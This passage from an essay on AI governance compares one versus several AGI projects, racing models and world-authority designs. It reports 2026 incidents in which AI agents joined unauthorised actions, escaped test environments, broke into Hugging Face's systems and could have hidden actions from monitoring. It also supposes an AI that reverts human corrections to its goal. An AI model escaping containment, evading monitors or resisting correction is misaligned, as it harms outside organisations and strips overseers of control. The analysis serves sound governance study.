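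Other findings depend on conditions that societies rarely have. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell exactly which groups had failed. Most tasks took a few dozen turns at most, while the Chinese government often needed more than a year to verify a single harvest. The workers also had no reason to fear the orchestrators, which had no careers to protect. In a society, frightened subordinates may keep a coordinator badly informed, as they did Mao in 1959, and the coordinator may punish the one person who reports the problem. The success of centralised groups at financial analysis does not show how well an orchestrator would do under those conditions.

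Group size may also matter. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents and found that adding more eventually stopped helping. A large group doesn't guarantee that enough agents will refuse to take part in something harmful. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the same unauthorised action, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

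An operator can also change a group's structure far more easily than a country can change its constitution. Kim and colleagues developed a formula to predict which arrangement would work best for a given task, and it was right in 87 per cent of held-out test cases. But when they applied it to three newer models on web navigation, it predicted that a hybrid group would work best for each, and a centralised or decentralised group did better in all three cases. An operator who sees such a result can switch to another arrangement the same day.

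None of these experiments tests rivalry between groups, because no group could see how another was doing, copy its methods or attract its users. To test it, researchers could give several separately run groups the same misleading instruction, reward their orchestrators for appearing to succeed, and let users move between groups. They could then compare how long the mistake lasted in these groups and in a single group of the same total size. They could also let some groups sabotage others, to see how much of any advantage over the single group remained.

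## Should advanced AI be built by one project or several?

Several of the rival companies that build AI agents hope to build AGI. Some plans for governing AI would merge the Western companies into a single project or close all but the leading one. One body would then have the final say over the West's most advanced AI, though not over China's.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single AGI project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). By "Western" they mostly mean American. They think nobody should be confident about the overall effect of centralising, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good.

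### Racing, security and power

A company that fears being overtaken may skimp on safety, or refuse to pause when its AI first becomes dangerous. A single project would have no Western competitor. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain in safety might be modest, because teams inside the project could still race one another, and because a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition can also encourage safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which are safer.

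Merging the American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the companies' computers might lengthen it, which would give the United States more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects. If the American merger gained four months and the Chinese one gained five, the United States would have less time to pause than before. A government that had created the merged project to beat China might also find a pause harder to justify to voters.

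Security mostly means stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A single project would have fewer systems to break into and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralising to help more against criminals than against China, which has the skill and the motive to try harder.

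They are more confident that centralising would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI. It would probably also work closely with the government, which would make each less independent of the other. A small group could then seize power more easily, for instance by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them.

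A government could build checks into a single project by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, requiring it to publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby politicians. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to its competitors. If a single project did the same, its customers could not switch to a competitor, so somebody with authority over the project would have to object.

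This argument is convincing about access to AI, because a company that withholds its products loses customers to its competitors. It is weaker about safety, because a company that skips a safety test loses customers only if they find out, and it may gain others by releasing its model sooner.

Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. A single project might only train and test the basic models, then share them with private companies. Several projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

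### The case for fewer projects

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that its makers can't control below 10 per cent. They accept that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion. It hardly matters who hoped to use an AI for a coup if the AI itself takes power from everybody. Many critics of their view start from a higher figure.

Critics also argue that each extra project adds another chance of a dangerous system. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes its control and causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5 per cent with one project and about 23 per cent with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. It cites a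 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The total would be closer to 5 per cent if the projects' errors were correlated, for example because all five used the same flawed training method. The calculation also assumes that the other projects' systems couldn't contain an AI that had escaped control. As with Hanson's rival powers, five projects are safer than one only if fewer than about one failure in five escapes containment. Critics think a much larger share would escape, because they expect attacking with advanced AI to be easier than defending against it.

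They make a similar point about theft. If several projects have equally capable models, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one.

### How much care do racing teams take?

The 5 per cent figure is also based on a fixed level of danger for each project, although racing may increase that danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

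A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they think another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

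s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5. Cutting corners can make up for a lack of skill when µ is 1, but skill matters much more when µ is 5.

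| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

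It is dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities when the leaders are close. If every team knows that the best is only 0.1 ahead of the next, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In a later model, from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when small leads decide the race. Otherwise it tends to help, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. An outside evaluator who publishes a company's capabilities therefore informs the public but also shows competitors how close they are, which could make the race safer or more dangerous.

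The model can't show whether rivals help catch honest mistakes. In it, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution, and complete precautions never fail. Real developers may do their best and still be wrong about what is safe.

Some evidence suggests that people become less careful in races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices to falling behind and to how opponents behaved. But the race was short and artificial, the risk fell on the participant who took it, and these patterns came from exploratory analysis.

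Governments might be able to reduce the pressure to race without a merger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies with an assumed 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. In every case it reports, removing the contest between them closes most of the gap between racing and full coordination. This suggests that reducing what the winner stands to gain could achieve much of what a merger would.

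### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a different kind of merger in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside it.

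MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling the result. Several features serve this second purpose:

- Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
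- If the technology allows, the project encrypts the weights and divides them among the founders, and nobody can use them unless two-thirds of the founders agree.
- Half of the computing power is outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country have access to switches that shut the data centres down.
- The treaty is temporary. Members must agree permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

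The voting rule is weaker than it looks because the United States could reach two-thirds alone. It would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that accept limits on their own AI training 10 per cent. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. The only remaining restraint would be the requirement for the founders' separate consent, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits.

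The plan deliberately lets the United States make most other decisions by itself, since they need only a simple majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need influence over only a few decisions, and that giving them more would make the plan less feasible and more bureaucratic.

MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is a good reason to expect the founders to resist an American takeover, but mutual fear is less help if they all make the same mistake. Nine governments that trusted the same flawed safety test would have no reason to use their switches, and they would have no competing project from which to learn of a better test. Because the treaty would be temporary, they would at least have to reconsider the institution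 when it expired, unless by then it had in effect become a world government that nobody could replace.

MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and he doesn't currently intend to develop the idea further.

### Did rivals check one another in 2026?

Competing developers can test one another's systems. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models (OpenAI 2025). VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that no single team can explore all the useful ways of testing a model. Such cross-testing is an advantage of having several developers, provided they don't all overlook the same faults.

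Such tests can miss the most serious problems. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A competitor normally sees only the finished model.

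Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably played a role, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and METR began investigating that too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

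ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the Hugging Face revelations started a wave of similar admissions. One company's scandal may have led others to examine their own records. Competition could explain this if each company wanted to look more honest than its rivals, but they may also have feared that a victim or an investigator would expose them.

OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups hadn't verified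 this.

Both companies also paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown ways to escape. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

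The companies' own discoveries and outside investigations prompted these pauses, and there is no sign that a competitor did. Competition didn't prevent the pauses either. It may have shortened them, but OpenAI may have resumed after 11 days because it had finished the repairs.

### Promises to admit outsiders

Competition had a clearer effect after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He called for slower progress in AI and promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei also proposed later steps, in which the industry would coordinate its pace and countries would cooperate.

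Rivalry doesn't fully explain these promises. Amodei wrote after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Altman's promise followed widespread alarm about the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord committing them to outside audits. The accord was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry.

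Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Six METR employees now work there with broad access to internal tools, but not to customers' data or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, but it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group.

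OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, describes a four-month pilot for a team of six in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. A safety researcher says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

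Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier commitment. ITPro gives political pressure more of the credit for the programme. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

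OpenAI made a strong promise within days of a rival's example, but two months later it hadn't followed up with equally strong terms. Hadshar and Davidson worried that a single project could go back on its checks because they would be only a matter of policy. OpenAI's promise was also only a matter of policy, even with Anthropic competing against it. Customers can compare prices and capabilities much more easily than evaluators' contracts.

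Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. If the fear is real, the evaluators may have the same problem as a ruler whose officials are afraid to report bad news.

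Most of the scrutiny in 2026 came from people who weren't building competing models. Hugging Face could still have reported a break-in by a single national project, and METR could still have investigated it if the project had given METR access. But the government might have classified the incident, and California might have found it much harder to sue a federal project than a private company. Researchers who resigned in protest would have had no other Western developer to join.

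## Could a permanent world authority keep correcting itself?

A single Western AI project would still have competition from China, and governments could still investigate it or shut it down. A world authority would have nobody outside it, so any correction would have to come from within. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton, his term for such an authority, might keep "an internal ecology of different societies" to make up for having none outside it. A machine singleton might use evolutionary methods to increase its internal variety, much as the operator of FunSearch does with separate groups of programs, called islands.

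But Bostrom expects the machine to do this only if variety helps it achieve its goals. Almost any ruler would benefit if a region found a cheaper way to remove salt from seawater. If a region prospers after rejecting the rulers' favourite policy, however, its success embarrasses them even though it is useful to everyone else.

Suppose a self-governing region's inventions are worth 2 units a year to the rulers. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the region's success inspires a movement that drives them from office, which they would count as a loss of 100 units. On average they lose 5 units a year and gain 2, so they will want to end the region's self-government even if it is worth 50 units a year to the public. China's central government stopped rewarding local policy experiments after 2013, and no city or province could make it start again.

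### Can a promise bind the strongest power?

The authority could promise at its founding never to interfere with self-governing regions. But once the regions had given up their armies, nothing outside the authority could force it to keep its word. This is an example of the commitment problem that James Fearon described.

A promise can still restrain individual rulers. If the singleton is a democratic republic, its president can't abolish a region when judges declare the order unlawful and the police refuse to carry it out. This can work without an outside power, but only if enough people expect others to refuse too. A police officer who disobeys alone loses her job, but the order fails if half the police join her. A written constitution helps because it gives them all the same definition of a breach.

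The constitution gives less protection if the legislature, courts and police all agree to change it. The same may be true if machines replace the police, because a ruler could then give an order that no human had the chance to refuse.

### How earlier tyrannies ended

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, a single state ruling the world. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

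Kant therefore expected a universal despotism to be terrible but temporary. His reason for expecting it to collapse is weaker now, because cameras and instant communication let a government control distant districts much better than an eighteenth-century monarch could. Bostrom thinks surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable.

In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan notes that none of the main totalitarian states of the twentieth century lasted very long in its most extreme form. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market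 economy.

Caplan thinks the survival of past totalitarian regimes depended on finding successors as committed as their founders. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind. But what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could raise its future leaders without any knowledge of alternatives.

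Succession matters because each new ruler might be a reformer. A regime that changes its ruler every 20 years will go through 50 successions in a thousand years. To have an even chance of avoiding a reformer throughout, it must keep the chance of choosing one below about 1.4 per cent each time. If new medicine let each ruler govern for a century, there would be only ten successions, and the regime could tolerate a chance of almost 7 per cent each time.

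The historical evidence for Caplan's theory is thin because it comes from a few regimes. *Stable totalitarianism* also lists failed successions, war and resistance among the usual causes of collapse. But North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, even though South Korea has become far more prosperous.

One reader replied to Caplan that a world government would deprive a would-be dictator of a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers. That is an advantage of having no rivals, but rulers can also use enemies at home as an excuse, as Mao did in the Anti-Rightist Campaign.

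In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government that turned out to be worse than the threat. His warning is a reason to examine such fears carefully, but it doesn't show whether any particular fear, such as the one raised by the vulnerable world hypothesis, is exaggerated.

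### Nowhere else to go

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, thinks global despotism would be the gravest danger of a world government, but he considers it more likely that people would lose the option to emigrate. He values people's freedom to move to a better-governed place, which he calls "foot voting", and for that reason he supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and opposes world government. Most voters have little reason to study policy because a single vote almost never decides an election, but someone choosing where to live has good reason to learn about a government because she will get the one she chooses.

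Somin admits that a world government might make it easier to move between regions by abolishing border controls. That could be a large gain for somebody who can't get a visa today. But moving would only help her escape bad regional policies, because the world government's own policies would apply everywhere.

People could still vote out a world government as long as it stayed democratic. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, its chance of becoming a dictatorship would be 63 per cent, not 37 per cent as he says, which is its chance of staying democratic throughout. The correct figure strengthens his argument, though the yearly risk is only an assumption.

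He thinks the real risk could be higher, because most people worldwide have lived in a liberal democracy only briefly or never. Even so, he guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of creating a world government is far below 50 per cent.

### How AI could keep a goal unchanged

Caplan's tyrants were mortal, and successors interpret old ideals in new ways. Machines may not have this problem. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals, and to run institutions that pursue them competently, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They define "lock-in" as a situation in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change. Their conclusion depends on people learning how to give AI the goals they intend, and on the institution having enough power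 to defend itself.

Digital information can last this long because computers can copy it exactly and repair the copies. Suppose the institution stores its goals in a file of a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in any year. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a year. With three copies, a computer could compare them once a year and restore each bit to the majority value. This repair would fail only when the same bit changed in at least two copies in the same year, which would happen about once in 330 years. With seven copies, it would fail about once in 29 trillion years.

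The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a virus altered all seven in the same way, comparing them would not reveal the change. The institution would therefore do better to keep copies in different places and on different kinds of machine.

Storing a goal is easier than making sure a learning system keeps following it. Whatever goals today's AI systems have are spread through the same numbers as everything else they have learned, rather than kept in a separate file, so learning new facts might also change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies of the original system, which could be restarted to judge whether its successors were still following its goals. A restarted copy might not understand the world after a million years of change, but the successors could explain the changes, and other copies could check their explanations.

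Before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is such a report, but nobody can test its conclusions by experiment for even a small part of the period it covers.

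### When the goal is wrong

Suppose the founders of a world authority tell its AI to minimise deaths from infectious disease. The AI finds that it can save many lives by permanently banning weddings, concerts and other large gatherings. It may be very good at correcting its methods. If a ventilation system spreads disease, for example, the AI will notice and try another.

People then ask the AI to give some weight to company and pleasure as well. The AI compares the seven copies of its goal and finds them identical. None of them includes pleasure, so if a programmer added it, the AI would treat the change as an error and restore the original. The goal preservation works perfectly, but it prevents the correction that people need.

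The founders could instead tell the AI to carry out whatever an elected assembly decides, and to protect the elections. If a president cancelled one, the AI would treat that as a deviation and hold the election anyway. The same technology that could preserve a bad goal could also enforce Bostrom's promise to keep different societies, which might otherwise have nobody to enforce it. This may be the best way to bind the strongest power. But whoever controls the AI's training could make it loyal to a person instead.

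A voting procedure may also become outdated. If digital minds gained the vote, a country could win elections by copying its citizens. So even a system that preserved only a procedure would need a way to revise it, with safeguards against people using revisions to seize power.

### From AI project to world government

A permanent authority might emerge without anybody planning a world state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It assumes that the project's AI does what its developers want, and that AI then speeds up its own development enormously.

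The project has to decide what goals and rules to give its AI. By default, its governing board would have the final say whenever these were unclear or needed changing. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The project itself would then decide whether to give power back.

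Forethought calls this speculative, and competitors might catch up before it happened. A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its own government could watch it and take it over. Foreign governments could threaten a national project with war or refuse to supply the parts needed to make its chips. A coalition would be harder to stop because it could include the countries that make those parts and would have fewer potential enemies. A coalition may therefore reduce the risk that one country becomes a world dictator, but increase the risk that the project gains power over everyone else.

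Forethought makes these recommendations, and says it holds them only weakly:

- A government should lead the project instead of a company, because corporate rules aren't designed to control political power.
- Several democratic countries should share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.
- The first arrangement should be temporary, since people may design a better one later with AI's help.
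- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get far more influence per person than large ones.
- Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their independence. Otherwise they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

These features become more desirable if the project might turn into a world government, but other considerations could outweigh them. For instance, a government project might concentrate power more than a private one because governments face fewer checks than companies.

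The recommendation to share control rests partly on a simple model in a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026). If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four leaders would have to conspire to do it, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the leaders are independent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a crisis or ideology turns all four towards autocracy together, while each leader's overall chance stays at 20 per cent, the risk rises to about 2.1 per cent, 13 times as high.

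A reader similarly worried that one political movement might win power in several member countries at once, because people often agree more with foreigners who share their ideology than with opponents at home. The reader suggested designing global institutions to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

Forethought excludes authoritarian countries partly because of a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent, which would still be a large minority in a coalition that might govern everyone.

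### Dividing powers between regions

A federal world government could control weapons of mass destruction centrally and leave farming, schools and most policing to the regions. This division helps most with trying an alternative, one of the four steps of correction, because a region can change its own policy without permission. It also helps people notice mistakes by comparing regions. If one region banned fertiliser, the others would keep making it and could sell that region rice.

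Somin doubts that such a division would last. He points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. Politicians also practise what he calls "fair weather federalism", defending regional powers only when it suits their party. Still, he thinks federalism has had some successes and has often kept governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been.

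Many transfers of power have a reasonable purpose. About 140 governments have endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies, but Somin expects many not to pass the necessary laws. A world government could impose the tax. He thinks that would destroy useful competition between countries, while supporters would say it stopped countries from undercutting one another. If the centre takes over whenever somebody finds a problem like this, the regions may lose most of their freedom even though no single decision looks like a seizure of power.

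Regions with their own armies could resist a world authority, but they could also fight one another. The more military power they keep, the more the world resembles today's. Federalism also can't help with decisions that affect every region at once, such as releasing aerosols into the atmosphere.

### Expiry dates

If an institution's powers end on a fixed date, its supporters have to argue for renewing them. This makes the institution easier to replace, and it lets a government drop a failed arrangement without admitting that it was a mistake. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill bases his AGI project, is an encouraging example. Its 1964 interim agreement gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and required it to call talks on a permanent agreement. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent, according to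 Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

But a world authority would lack the reasons the United States had to keep its word. The United States wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union set up a rival satellite system in 1971. The network also needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States needed their cooperation.

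The rule for renewing an authority's powers matters as much as the date they expire. If 55 per cent of members want the authority to continue, it ends if renewal requires a two-thirds vote, but survives if a two-thirds vote is needed to end it. Under the second rule, it would survive with only 34 per cent support. Automatic expiry gives much better protection against a bad authority, but members may be afraid to let the powers lapse if they expect war or chaos to follow. They would need a successor ready before the deadline.

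A powerful authority might also ignore the date. MacAskill's plan to divide the AI's encrypted weights among the founding countries could make this harder if the countries had to supply their parts again each year, because the authority would lose its AI unless they did. This would work only if the authority hadn't kept a complete copy of the weights.

### A right to leave

Protected exit could mean that people can move freely between regions, or that a region can leave the authority. Movement between regions helps people notice a bad regional policy and gives the regional government a reason to admit it. It helps much less when the central government makes the mistake. A central government that wanted to hide its mistake could also stop people from moving, as many governments have done within their own borders.

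Allowing regions to secede would let people try an alternative to the central authority itself, and perhaps eventually replace it. But a region that could leave and defend itself would be an independent power, so the authority would no longer be a singleton. If the authority exists to keep anyone from having dangerous weapons, it can't safely let a region leave and build them. It could let regions leave if they accepted weapons inspections, but the inspectors would need some way to force entry, and the authority could use that as an excuse to take the region back.

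So exit would be safest for communities too small to threaten anyone, but they would also have the least power to stop the authority from breaking its promise.

### Courts and auditors

Auditors help with the first step, noticing mistakes, because they can check official figures and visit places that officials would rather hide. Courts rarely judge whether a policy works, so a court might have upheld Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban as lawful. Courts help more by protecting people who notice mistakes, such as a dismissed scientist or a newspaper, and by ordering a government to hold an election on time, which lets voters replace it.

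Both depend on who appoints them. Suppose a world court has nine judges who serve for 18 years, with one leaving every two years. A ruler who fills each vacancy will have appointed five of the nine after about ten years. In a country where governments change often, several parties will have chosen the judges, but a ruler who never leaves will eventually choose them all. Letting regions or professional bodies appoint some of the judges would slow this down, as long as the ruler didn't control those regions or bodies too.

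Auditors also need money, access and permission to publish. OpenAI's outside evaluators face limits on which employees they can talk to and what they can report. A world authority could impose similar limits, and its auditors couldn't move to a freer country to publish their findings. Even honest auditors would miss a mistake they shared with the authority, for instance because both relied on the same AI model. They would be more useful if they collected some of their own evidence and used different methods.

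Judges and auditors cannot make a government act if the police ignore them, so their findings matter only if enough other people are willing to enforce them.

### Waiting before irreversible choices

If nobody can undo a decision, the last step of correction is impossible. A waiting period beforehand gives people more time to notice problems, and lets decision-makers change their minds before they have a mistake to admit. Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw, and each month of study has a 20 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody has found the flaw is 80 per cent after one month, but only about 7 per cent after a year.

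*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Robert Kennedy's account of the Cuban missile crisis to show why AI might make it harder to decide well. Kennedy, who helped manage the 13-day crisis, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a similar crisis would last about 31 hours. AI advisers might help, but people would still need time to think, and trial and error over a human lifetime would be much too slow.

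One proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States pause its most advanced AI development for one month once AI reached a certain level, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought doubts whether anyone could enforce this. A month is also short compared with the years Intelsat's members took to agree on their permanent arrangements.

Rulers could avoid a longer delay by declaring an emergency or claiming that a decision was reversible. An independent court could rule on such claims, but might not be able to stop an order that took effect within minutes. A technical lock that needed approval from several regions would be harder to evade, but it would also make it harder to respond to a real emergency.

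*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much longer wait, possibly decades, until people can develop superintelligence safely. Someone would have to judge when that was, and officials whose jobs and powers depended on the ban might keep finding reasons to extend it. Waiting can also do permanent harm, since lifting the ban later wouldn't help people who had already died of a disease that the postponed technology might have cured.
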